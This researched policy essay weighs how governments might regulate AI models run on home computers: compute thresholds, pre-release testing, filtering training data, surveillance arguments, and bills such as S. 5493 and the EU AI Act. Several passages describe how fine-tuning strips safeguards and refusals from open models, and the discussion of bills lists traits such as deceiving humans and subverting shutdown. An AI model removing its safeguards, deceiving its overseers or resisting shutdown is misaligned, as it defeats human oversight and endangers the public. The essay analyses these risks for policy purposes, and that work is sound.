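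Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they expected models trained with that much compute, using the methods of 2025, not to be dangerous. If a dangerous ability took 10²⁶ FLOP today, the same arithmetic would give a wait of more than nine years, so five years is not a forecast of when home training will become dangerous. The arithmetic does support a weaker claim, that no fixed limit on chips will work forever while methods keep improving.

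### Restricting research to protect home computers

Scher and colleagues conclude that governments must also stop research that makes training cheaper. Their proposed agreement would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many locations, and on AI chips. It would not restrict research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. Nobody could fund, teach or publish research that is prohibited outright.

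Steady progress would give plenty of warning, but they also worry about sudden advances. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, by itself cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. Another invention like that could make a small hidden cluster dangerous almost immediately, and a new approach to AI might not need much computing power at all.

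Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they worked and placing auditors in some organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. The agreement would protect the privacy of millions of computer owners by watching a much smaller number of researchers. Each researcher would bear a far heavier burden than someone who needed a licence to run a model on a laptop, and the drafters themselves call restricting research "normally a bad idea".

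Kapoor and Narayanan draw the opposite conclusion from the same risk of a breakthrough, and would put society's defences first. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be too hard to defend against, and that even where defences can eventually succeed, attackers may get a head start. The two sides disagree partly about whether it is harder for governments to protect hospitals and power grids or to stop researchers around the world from having and sharing a certain kind of idea.

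The ban on research into decentralised training is also the draft's main response to Jeremy Howard's worry that thousands of people could link their gaming computers. By the arithmetic above, about 320 cards could perform 10²⁴ operations in a year, though slow home connections would waste much of that capacity. The agreement would count these cards as one covered cluster because they work on the same task. But nobody would have a register of them, so the authorities would depend on informants, though a project that has to recruit hundreds of strangers would be hard to keep secret.

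### Running a model comes much sooner than training one

All of this concerns people who train a model from scratch at home, which hardly anyone needs to do. OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train gpt-oss-120b, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. The graphics card in the example would need about 1,600 years to do that much computation, but a high-memory laptop can run the finished model today.

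The threefold trend therefore gives the wrong date for when dangerous abilities will reach home computers. An ability reaches them once a company with a data centre trains a model that has it, someone makes a version small enough for a laptop, and someone publishes the weights. The delay behind the frontier has to be estimated from measured capability, and it has little to do with how fast a gaming card can train.

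This partly strengthens the case for upstream control. As long as a capable model can only come from a data centre, a rule on a few developers determines what everyone can run at home. But the rule has to work before the weights get out, and every developer has to follow it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If that company published its models, American laptop owners could then download them.

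### Amodei's narrower proposal

Amodei published his position on Anthropic's website in late July 2026, after the company had declined to sign the open letter on open weights. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says Anthropic has never advocated banning open weights. He thinks a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

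Amodei proposes three measures, all of which apply before people run a model on their own computers. The first is to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The second is to act against companies that distil competitors' models on an industrial scale. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration had considered sanctions on Chinese labs accused of this. Both measures mainly address Amodei's chief concern, that an authoritarian state might build the most powerful AI. He says this danger is the same whether or not the state publishes the weights.

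His third measure matters most for local inference. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, would have to pass tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release (alignment risks arise when a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei thinks open weights may carry more risk than closed ones, but he wants to use tests to decide that for each model.

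Amodei's proposal would be much milder than the MIRI draft for people who run models at home, because they could keep downloading new and better models as long as those models passed its tests. The draft restricts compute because its limits have to apply before training, whereas Amodei's tests only have to come before release, so they can measure the finished model.

The statement doesn't explain what should happen to a model that fails the tests. The developer of a closed model can add filters, restrict access to vetted customers, and correct mistakes later. If tests show that an open-weight model gives serious help to someone making a biological weapon, the developer has to remove the ability in a way that users can't undo, or not publish the model. So although Amodei rejects a ban on open weights as a category, compulsory tests with real consequences would in effect ban the publication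 of some models. That seems defensible if the tests are good and the danger is grave, but critics have a point when they predict that some open models would disappear under his plan.

The exemption would also cover fewer developers over time if the threshold stayed at a fixed level of dangerous ability, because cheaper training would let smaller developers reach it. A university lab that is exempt today could need a test in a few years without spending any more on training. Raising the threshold as the most capable models improve would keep these developers exempt, but it would also exempt models with abilities that the tests were meant to catch.

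Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and that China's government would have to take part. Otherwise, home users could choose a model from a country that didn't test. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible, because China has its own interest in preventing them.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer that wants to publish a model safely needs a safeguard that still works after users modify the model. Training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't provide one, because the knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights and users can recover it by fine-tuning.

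In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge of risky biology out of a language model by filtering its training data. They checked every document against a list of terms from papers on the subject and kept those containing fewer than two of the terms, about nine in ten. A small language model trained to recognise risky biology could then identify which of the rest to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. In their strictest version, they skipped the second step and removed every document the list had flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

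Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on either filtered or unfiltered data, then tested them on questions about biology relevant to weapons. Many of the original questions were too easy to guess (always choosing the longest answer scored 46%), so they also used harder subsets. When the models couldn't compare the possible answers, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. They showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge.

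The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the attack substantially better than models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly broke one of the leading alternative safeguards.

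A home user could carry out an attack like that. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this attack took about 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The graphics card in the earlier example could do that in a day and a half, given enough memory. The MIRI draft would require approval only for training that uses about 800 times as much computation, so it would not stop people from stripping safeguards out of published models.

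Filtering has a clear weakness. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it. One of the safeguards added after training made this harder, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that anyone who can find the right passage could also read it without a model. But a capable model might still help a novice understand and combine many passages. The tests measured factual knowledge and didn't show whether a filtered model could help someone carry out an attack.

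Filtering also removes the knowledge for everyone, including vaccine researchers. Anthropic calls it "a blunt instrument" because a developer that wants one version for a vetted laboratory and another for the public has to train two models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a way to get both versions from one model. They added a small removable module to each layer of the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trained on virology, for example, they updated the virology module more often than the general weights, which they sometimes froze. The virology knowledge collected mostly in that module, and deleting the module removed most of the knowledge.

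In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters that kept knowledge of four sensitive subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, in separate modules. Switching modules on and off made this one model behave much like five models trained on differently filtered data. Knowledge removed this way was hard to restore through malicious fine-tuning, whereas knowledge deleted from a finished model by another method came back almost completely. When half of the training data had no subject labels, as often happens in practice, the modular model kept sensitive knowledge separate better than filtering did.

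A developer could in principle publish such a model without its sensitive modules and keep the full version for vetted users. The largest model that Roland and colleagues trained has 5 billion parameters, which would fit easily on an ordinary laptop. But nobody has yet shown how to turn one of these models into a chatbot that follows instructions, and Anthropic has not used the method in its products. As the models grew, removal worked better relative to an ordinary model of the same size. But after removal, larger models still contained more knowledge of the removed subject, and a regulator would care about that absolute level.

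Both methods suit dangers that depend on specialised facts. They may work less well against hacking, because much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming knowledge. They also protect the public only if every developer of sufficiently capable open models uses them, since a home user who wants the missing knowledge can otherwise download a different model.

### When the weights are already public

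The most serious objection to controlling training and release is that it can come too late. Scher and colleagues concede that if someone has already trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm when people run it, governments would have to control inference as well as training. They write that this would take "more invasive measures" than anything in their draft.

The draft doesn't even prevent people from shrinking such a model to fit a laptop. Someone could fine-tune an existing model with 30 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of the larger model's answers. By the same rule of six operations, this would take about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a fifth of the amount that requires approval. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep without monitoring, would finish in about 32 hours. The result would probably be weaker than the original but would run on a good laptop.

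Their answer is to act early, so they set the limit below the level they consider dangerous. That was easier to defend in 2025, because developers have since published much stronger weights, including those of Kimi K3, and the draft lacks the political agreement it needs. If no published model is dangerous enough to justify controls on inference, rules on training and release can still keep it that way, but even a perfect treaty on training would not remove a dangerous model that people have already downloaded.

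Some upstream proposals would also use hardware to restrict how models are run. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues for hard limits on the computation used to run AI as well as to train it, with security features built into specialised AI chips. Only a handful of companies make these chips, so governments could enforce the rule at the factory. But the limits would not affect computers people already own, and extending them to new gaming cards and laptops would turn an upstream rule into a direct control on what people run at home.

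## The case for rules that reach small local models

Rules on frontier training and release leave out most of the models that people can run on a laptop. A developer can train a small model with far less computing power than those rules usually cover, and anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. Supporters of a third position think policy should deal with small models too. They worry mainly about fraud, fake images and propaganda, which may not require a very capable model, whereas the argument for the strictest rules concerns mass murder.

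### Ability that training compute doesn't measure

A compute threshold works if dangerous abilities require a lot of training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several reasons why that link is weakening, including better training methods, distillation, and the gains from using more computation when running a finished model. A user can let the model reason at length, give it documents to consult, or have it attempt a task many times and keep the best result. None of this adds to the training compute, so the model stays below the threshold.

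If a model succeeds at a task in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A laptop could make the 20 attempts overnight. Repeated attempts only help when the user can tell which one succeeded, which is easy for a computer program that either runs or crashes but much harder for a laboratory procedure that the user doesn't understand.

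### How fast models are shrinking

In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Prateek Puri of RAND, an American policy research organisation, makes the fullest case that small models need attention. Puri counts a model as small if it has fewer than 30 billion parameters, about the most a good ordinary laptop can run.

Puri used a public leaderboard on Hugging Face to average the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six tests, which covered mathematics, science questions, reasoning and following instructions. For each date, Puri took the models that beat a given average and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For an average of 35%, that size dropped about tenfold in a year. At that rate, a score that needed 70 billion parameters one year would need 7 billion the next.

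The tenfold figure calls for some caution. Puri consulted most of the web sources in May 2025, so the year in question probably ended around then. The best model on the leaderboard averaged 52%, so 35% is a middling score. Puri grants that developers may have tuned their models to do well on the tests. The measure, the size that a quarter of the models fall below, can also drop simply because hobbyists upload many variants of small models. Still, the curves for other scores and for each test separately fell in a similar way, and few people in the field would dispute that the size needed for a given score has been falling.

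### Four simulated campaigns

Puri next estimated how much computing power an attacker would need for four kinds of campaign, each based on a real case.

| Campaign | Real case | What the model has to produce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing | Fraud against the company Ubiquiti, 2015 | 2,500–25,000 emails in 15–30 days |
| Disinformation | Automated accounts tweeting about Brexit | 50,000–100,000 posts in 15–30 days |
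| Voice cloning | Phone scams reported in 2023 | A spoken reply within 1–2 seconds |
| Sexual deepfakes | The DeepNude app, 2019 | 75,000–150,000 images in 50–100 days |

Puri measured how heavily small text, image and audio models used an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and scaled the results up to a whole campaign. Puri simulated thousands of variations and widened the ranges tenfold in both directions to allow for omitted steps and more efficient software. Most of the resulting range for each campaign lay within the capacity of a single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for even the highest estimates.

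A rough calculation supports this for text. The Brexit accounts posted about 65,000 tweets in two weeks, or about 4.9 million tokens at 75 tokens per tweet. A MacBook Pro with an M5 Pro chip can run a 30-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens a second at most. At that speed, it would write all the tweets in under three days.

Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough to carry out these campaigns, but expects that they soon will be if they aren't already. Puri cites direct evidence from one experiment, in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters wrote political messages that persuaded people about as well as those of many larger models. Other evidence is weaker. Claude 3.5, a large closed model, could write phishing emails as persuasive as an expert's, and Puri notes that several open models of up to 32 billion parameters have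 since overtaken it on a popular ranking. But that ranking measures which chatbot answers people prefer, so a model could rank highly without being good at deceiving people.

The simulation also covers only the part of each campaign that a model can do. For the phishing case, Puri assumes that the attacker has already broken into the company's email accounts. The Brexit campaign used 13,000 automated accounts, which someone had to create and keep running. Companies can stop an attack at these points without knowing which model wrote the text. The Ubiquiti fraud, which cost the company more than $46 million, happened years before anyone could run a capable language model at home. Policymakers need to know the marginal risk, meaning the harm that small models add, and an estimate of computing power doesn't measure that.

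### Why a lower threshold would hit ordinary users

If small models are dangerous, a government could try to restrict much smaller amounts of computing power. Puri tested this idea by estimating how much computing power some ordinary tasks need.

| Ordinary task | Trillions of operations |
| --- | --- |
| Transcribing 8 hours of calls in a 20-seat call centre | 10–100 |
| Screening a 1,000-person company's email for phishing for 8 hours | 100–1,000 |
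| Spotting objects for a self-driving car for 4 hours | 10,000–100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000–1 million |
| Training a recommendation engine once | 1–10 million |

Puri reports that each of these tasks needs more computation than any of the harmful campaigns. That looks too strong, because the first two tasks in the table need far less than writing the Brexit tweets. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a model with 7 billion parameters would need about 69,000 trillion operations to write the tweets' 4.9 million tokens (2 × 7 billion × 4.9 million).

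The policy conclusion still holds, because it requires only that some legitimate work uses more computation than the propaganda campaigns do. The same model could write between 100,000 and a million tweets with the computation that biologists use to predict those 559 protein structures. Any limit on computing power low enough to stop the propagandist would stop the biologists first. The amount of computation also doesn't indicate a user's purpose, since writing a fraudulent email takes no more computation than writing an honest one.

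Puri's comparison concerns the computing power needed to run models, which controls on chip sales restrict. Legal thresholds usually apply to training, and lowering them would cause a similar problem. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens uses about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. That is less than a hundredth of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A threshold low enough to include this model would also cover many small developers, regardless of what their models could do.

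### Rules that don't depend on size

Puri therefore looks at other measures, starting with tests of what a model can do. Amodei's proposal already uses such tests, so being small would not exempt a model with a dangerous ability. But his tests cover cyber, biological and alignment risks, and a model that writes convincing scam messages could pass all of them. Extending the tests to persuasion and deception would fill that gap, but it would be difficult. Puri warns that tests go out of date quickly and that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them while keeping the ability. Filters also struggle with fraud, because the script for a phone scam can look much like the script for an honest sales call.

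*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes making commercial distributors of open-weight models liable for foreseeable harm, in proportion to their responsibility. It takes the idea from the EU's revised product liability law, which treats software as a product. This rule could cover models of any size without regulating the people who run them on their own computers. But it would not cover the many people who modify models and give them away. The paper also argues that closing off open weights would move the problem to places where governments can see less of it.

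A stricter rule would ban people from possessing certain models, as British law does for AI tools made to produce images of child sexual abuse. Such a ban is harder to defend for general-purpose language models, which have many lawful uses, than for tools that have almost none.

### Sokhansanj's voluntary safeguards

Sokhansanj starts from the same gap as Puri but pays more attention to how easily people can remove a model's safeguards. In May 2025 he asked models for false information about an election. Almost all the models on company servers refused, while those on his MacBook generally complied. The local models mostly refused to encourage political violence, but a modified 8-billion-parameter model gave explicit instructions for attacks. He presents these tests as a demonstration, not a rigorous study. Other researchers had removed nearly all the refusals from a 70-billion-parameter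 model for under $200.

He proposes several measures, and the technical ones are voluntary:

- Provenance tracking. Writers, journalists and programmers would label AI-generated material by agreed standards, and their communities would enforce the labels through reputation and peer review. Compulsory labels would threaten anonymity, and people can strip them out anyway.
- Safe computing environments. Software around the model would check that nobody had tampered with it and would enforce limits that the user chose. A parent could set limits for a child, and a therapist could block material that might harm patients.
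- Community governance. Open-source projects, professional bodies and the people whom AI affects would help to set the rules, alongside governments. Volunteers would also watch public code repositories for early signs of dangerous projects.
- Liability safe harbours. The law would shield developers and users from lawsuits over harm they couldn't reasonably have anticipated, provided they had taken recognised precautions. Ohio already does something like this for companies that suffer data breaches despite reasonable security.

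Most of Sokhansanj's proposals would help careful people but do little to stop malicious ones. The owner of the computer can turn off the safe environment, and a fraudster has no reason to label fake messages. He designed them this way to preserve the privacy and independence that make local models worth having. A parent who wants a safe chatbot for a child would still benefit, even if criminals ignored the proposals.

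The safe harbours could have a wider effect, because they give the companies behind popular programs for running models a reason to build in precautions, and most users probably keep the default settings. But a safe harbour is only valuable to someone who might otherwise lose a lawsuit, and Sokhansanj acknowledges that courts haven't settled who is liable when an AI model causes harm. He also reports the criticism that such laws can become blanket immunity for powerful companies. A safe harbour would give companies a stronger reason to take precautions if it were combined with the liability for distributors that *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes.

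### The argument for watching everyone

Neither Puri nor Sokhansanj asks governments to police laptops, and Sokhansanj writes that monitoring personal computers would be impractical and would "fundamentally violate individual rights". The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest argument for such monitoring in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The paper isn't about language models, but its reasoning applies to any cheap technology that many people have.

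Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A ban on nuclear research would fail, because somebody would leak the secret or work it out again. Confiscating glass would also fail, because pieces of it would remain everywhere. Of the millions of people able to destroy a city, some would do it, out of hatred, for ransom or to see what would happen. In reality the materials for a bomb are very hard to make, and Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky.

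His hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at preventing it. Three features of today's world create the danger. States can't reliably stop every individual from committing a serious crime, no global authority can make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. For technologies like the easy nuclear bomb, the argument has four premises:

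1. The technology lets one person or a small group do enormous damage.
2. Using it takes little skill, and the materials are everywhere.
3. Some of the people who could use it want to, and no punishment deters them.
4. No defence can keep the damage to a tolerable level.

If all four hold, the state has to catch attackers while they are still preparing. Bostrom describes a system that might do this, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of the world's income. The authorities wouldn't need to break encryption, because the cameras would record what people typed and what appeared on their screens, including conversations with an offline model.

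### What a laptop-sized model would have to do

The third premise is the easiest to accept, since millions of people can get models that run on a laptop. The first is very demanding, because Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade.

Suppose 100 million people have a certain model, and one in a million of them, or 100 people, would use it to kill as many people as possible. If each killed 100,000 people, the total would be 10 million. That would be appalling, but it is less than 1% of the deaths that Bostrom's definition requires. If the model instead gave each of them a 3% chance of releasing a virus that could kill billions, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. So to meet that definition, a laptop-sized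 model would probably have to help with something that spreads by itself, such as a pathogen or perhaps a computer worm that disabled power grids.

The second premise requires the model to remove whatever now stops these people. If they mainly lack knowledge, a model might supply it, and tests of biological capability try to measure how much it would help. If they lack laboratory skill, equipment or DNA, a model's text doesn't remove the obstacle, and governments can guard those things directly. Bostrom himself suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, rather than letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. The case for regulating local inference also requires that attackers depend on the model. If they could get the same help from a library, searching laptops for models would achieve little.

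Even if every premise held, the argument would give little support to moderate policing. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk by only about 5 to 10%. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would need one attacker or a million to devastate the world, and he treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. If the uncertainty covers *m* powers of ten, dividing the number of attackers by *k* reduces the risk by:

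reduction = log₁₀(*k*) ÷ *m*

For *k* = 2, a reduction of 5 to 10% means *m* is between 3 and 6. A licensing rule that stopped nine out of ten attackers from using a model would then cut the risk by only 17 to 33%. A government that accepted this reasoning would want near-perfect surveillance. A rule that determined people could evade would burden everyone else and reduce the risk only modestly.

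### Replies to Bostrom

The economist Robin Hanson, in a 2018 blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that individuals are becoming more destructive. He had never seen data to support the common claim that guns, poisons, germs and hacking let small groups do more and more damage. He quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, who had looked and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. The lack of a clear trend is a good reason not to assume that a dangerous technology is on its way, but it can't rule one out, because the easy nuclear bomb would have appeared without any earlier trend.

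Hanson also warns against basing law on extreme cases. If a government may act on an unlikely disaster that surveillance would prevent, he argues, it should also consider unlikely disasters that surveillance would cause, such as a tyranny that nobody can overthrow. Bostrom accepts that this danger is real. He calls his argument one reason for stronger policing, leaves open whether it outweighs the reasons against, and does not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true.

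In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggests that surveillance meant to stop people from destroying the world could increase the number who want to. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father during China's Cultural Revolution. A novel is weak evidence for a claim about real terrorists. Instead of surveillance, he would rather have researchers map possible technologies and find the dangerous ones before anyone builds them. Testing language models before release is a modest version of that approach.

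Others hope that defences such as vaccines and secure software will make the fourth premise false. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about this because the defences would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. It raises surveillance as a possible alternative and suggests that AI systems could do the watching and then have their memories wiped, so that no human would see private material. This might reduce snooping by officials, but it would not stop a government from changing what the systems looked for.

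The hardest disagreement is over when to start monitoring computers. One compromise is to wait until tests show that a small model could help someone kill millions. Bostrom objects that a surveillance system takes years to build, while a dangerous discovery could spread in days. He considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, with several independent bodies having to agree before anyone can see the data. He admits that this would make oppression more likely even if nobody intended it. For local models, building the system in advance would mean putting monitoring equipment in people's homes before anyone had found a model that justified using it.

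## Whether frontier rules, as written, cover a model on a laptop

Critics of frontier regulation often warn that it would police ordinary computer users. Whether a particular rule would do so depends largely on what it forbids and what triggers it. A ban on releasing a model applies to companies, but anyone who has the file would break a ban on possessing it. The trigger is usually an amount of training compute or a dangerous ability.

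A person can download an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters and run it at home. If the developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, training took about 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion = 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Most frontier rules apply only well above that amount of compute.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced this bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules, and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. Some violations would carry penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans control.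 It will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

The pause would not cover the 30-billion-parameter model. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, and after it ended, companies that build or sell such systems would need a charter from the department. Training the 30-billion-parameter model took about a quarter of that many operations, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which needs one of the best laptops to run, took about half.

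The ban on superintelligence also looks remote from home computers, but that depends on its wording. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published three weeks before the bill, included any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The first phrase seems to describe what home users do with open weights. Matching humans across a broad range is also not a very high bar, since laptop models already answer exam questions in dozens of subjects better than most people would. Stan describes the test in the bill itself as beating human performance in most domains or tasks, which no amount of fine-tuning at home would enable a 30-billion-parameter model to do today.

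The ban on precursors is a more serious threat to home users. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen reports in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that under the bill no person may "develop, possess, fund, or deploy" a system that displays even one of six traits, and that deploying includes internal use. The first trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development, and another is hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said it would also ban systems able to subvert shutdown commands.

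Schlangen mainly objects that the bill would impose penalties based on what a system could do, whether or not it had done any harm. He argues that it would outlaw models that frontier labs already have, because the bill's sponsors say today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research. He also objects that the bill never defines "recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI builds better AI, and that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A person is reckless, roughly, if they know of a serious risk and go ahead anyway.

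The sponsors were plainly thinking of companies. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said the bill would "stop AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control" and hold frontier labs to their promises to stop development if their safeguards fell behind. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs from AI. But prosecutors work from the text, and "no person may possess" covers individuals as well as companies.

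### A chat model, a coding agent and a hacking model

How far the precursor ban would reach depends on what the owner's model does.

Someone who uses the 30-billion-parameter model to draft letters and answer questions would probably be safe. The model can't automate AI research, and tests can settle whether it gives meaningful help with weapons. Deception is the trait that might bring it under the rules. Any chat model will write a lie if its owner asks for one, and Sokhansanj found that models on his laptop generally complied when he asked for false information about an election. If deceiving humans means being able to produce a convincing falsehood, every language model has the trait. But the phrase more naturally means misleading the people who are supposed to control the system, which is what researchers usually worry about. The words "could lead to" superintelligence support that narrower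 reading, unless a trait on the list counts automatically.

The coding agent is a harder case. Suppose a student's laptop runs a model that writes programs, tests them and fixes the errors, and the student uses it to train small language models for a university course. The agent automates part of the student's AI research and may make it several times faster. A good agent on a good laptop could qualify if "the process" means one person's research, but not if it means progress in the whole field, on which the student's agent has no measurable effect. It may also be unclear how large the acceleration must be. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Schlangen thinks people could argue over whether even that is a "great"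 acceleration.

Many coding agents also write new tools for themselves, keep notes that change how they behave later, and edit their own settings. On a literal reading of the law, they modify their own functions. The sponsors presumably meant a system that rewrites itself to become more capable, but an ordinary programmer would have to trust a prosecutor to read the law that way. American courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour, but that would help the student only once the case reached trial.

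The ban would cover a model that its owner has fine-tuned to break into computers, because the model displays a listed trait. Possessing it would break the ban even if the owner had never attacked anybody. That is a large change from ordinary computer crime law, which mainly punishes access without permission. The ban would also apply to the authorised security testers who, according to Mishcon de Reya, run open-weight models because commercial models refuse to help them, unless the bill or the new department exempted their work.

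Oddly, the pause has a compute threshold, but the precursor ban, on Schlangen's account, applies to any system with a listed trait. The sponsors may have wanted to catch a dangerous model however cheaply someone had trained it. That aim is reasonable, and people who worry about small models share it. But a ban that broad, combined with the word "possess", means that a bill about a few companies could apply to a student.

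Casar has since told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the next Congress and might win Republican votes. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to S. 5493. If the shorter bill copied the first trait and the list of verbs, it would have the same problem with the coding agent. A private member's bill in Britain also deals with precursors to superintelligence, but Pinsent Masons, a law firm, says its new offences would support a ban on development. The firm notes that such bills very rarely become law.

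### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act can cover small models without binding the people who run them. Its duties on general-purpose models fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, even for free. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

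The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the Act treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The training compute of the model in the example falls between these thresholds, so its developer has the basic duties of a general-purpose provider but not the ones for systemic risk.

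Those basic duties are fairly light for open-weight developers. A provider must normally write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The Act waives this requirement if the provider publishes the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. The provider must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The waiver doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

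The person at home has none of these duties, because they haven't put a model on the market. The Act calls people who use an AI system "deployers", but it excludes individuals who use one for purely personal, non-professional activity. A self-employed translator who runs the same model for clients is a deployer, though for most work that makes little difference, because deployers' duties depend mainly on what they use the system for. A small firm that sorted job applications with a laptop model would come under the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, as it would with a hosted model.

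Fine-tuning could in theory turn a user into a provider. The Commission's guidelines count someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used in the original training. For the model in the example, that threshold is 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or one five-hundredth of the threshold. The graphics card from the earlier calculations, which performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about 280 years to reach it. If the user cannot know or estimate the original training compute, the threshold for a model without systemic risk is instead a third of 10²³ FLOP, which the card would reach in about ten years. Even then, the duties would cover only the modification and would apply only if the user put the result on the market.

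A laptop-sized model, such as a small distilled one, could still end up in the EU's strictest category. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, based on its abilities, its number of users and other criteria. The provider would then have to test the model and reduce its risks, and the Commission could eventually order the provider to withdraw it. People who had already downloaded the model would not become offenders.

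Rules on developers can still affect Europeans who use their models. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in 2025, does not let individuals who live in the EU use them. Someone in Lyon who runs Llama 4 at home breaks no rule in the AI Act but has no licence from Meta. The restriction covers models that take images as well as text. Meta had earlier held such models back, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. That environment included data protection law, so the AI Act may be only partly responsible.

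### California and New York

The two main American frontier laws are narrower than the EU's. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about 37 times the compute used to train the model in the example.

Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the large developers. The law doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model, so a developer could publish a frontier model's weights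 as long as it also published the report.

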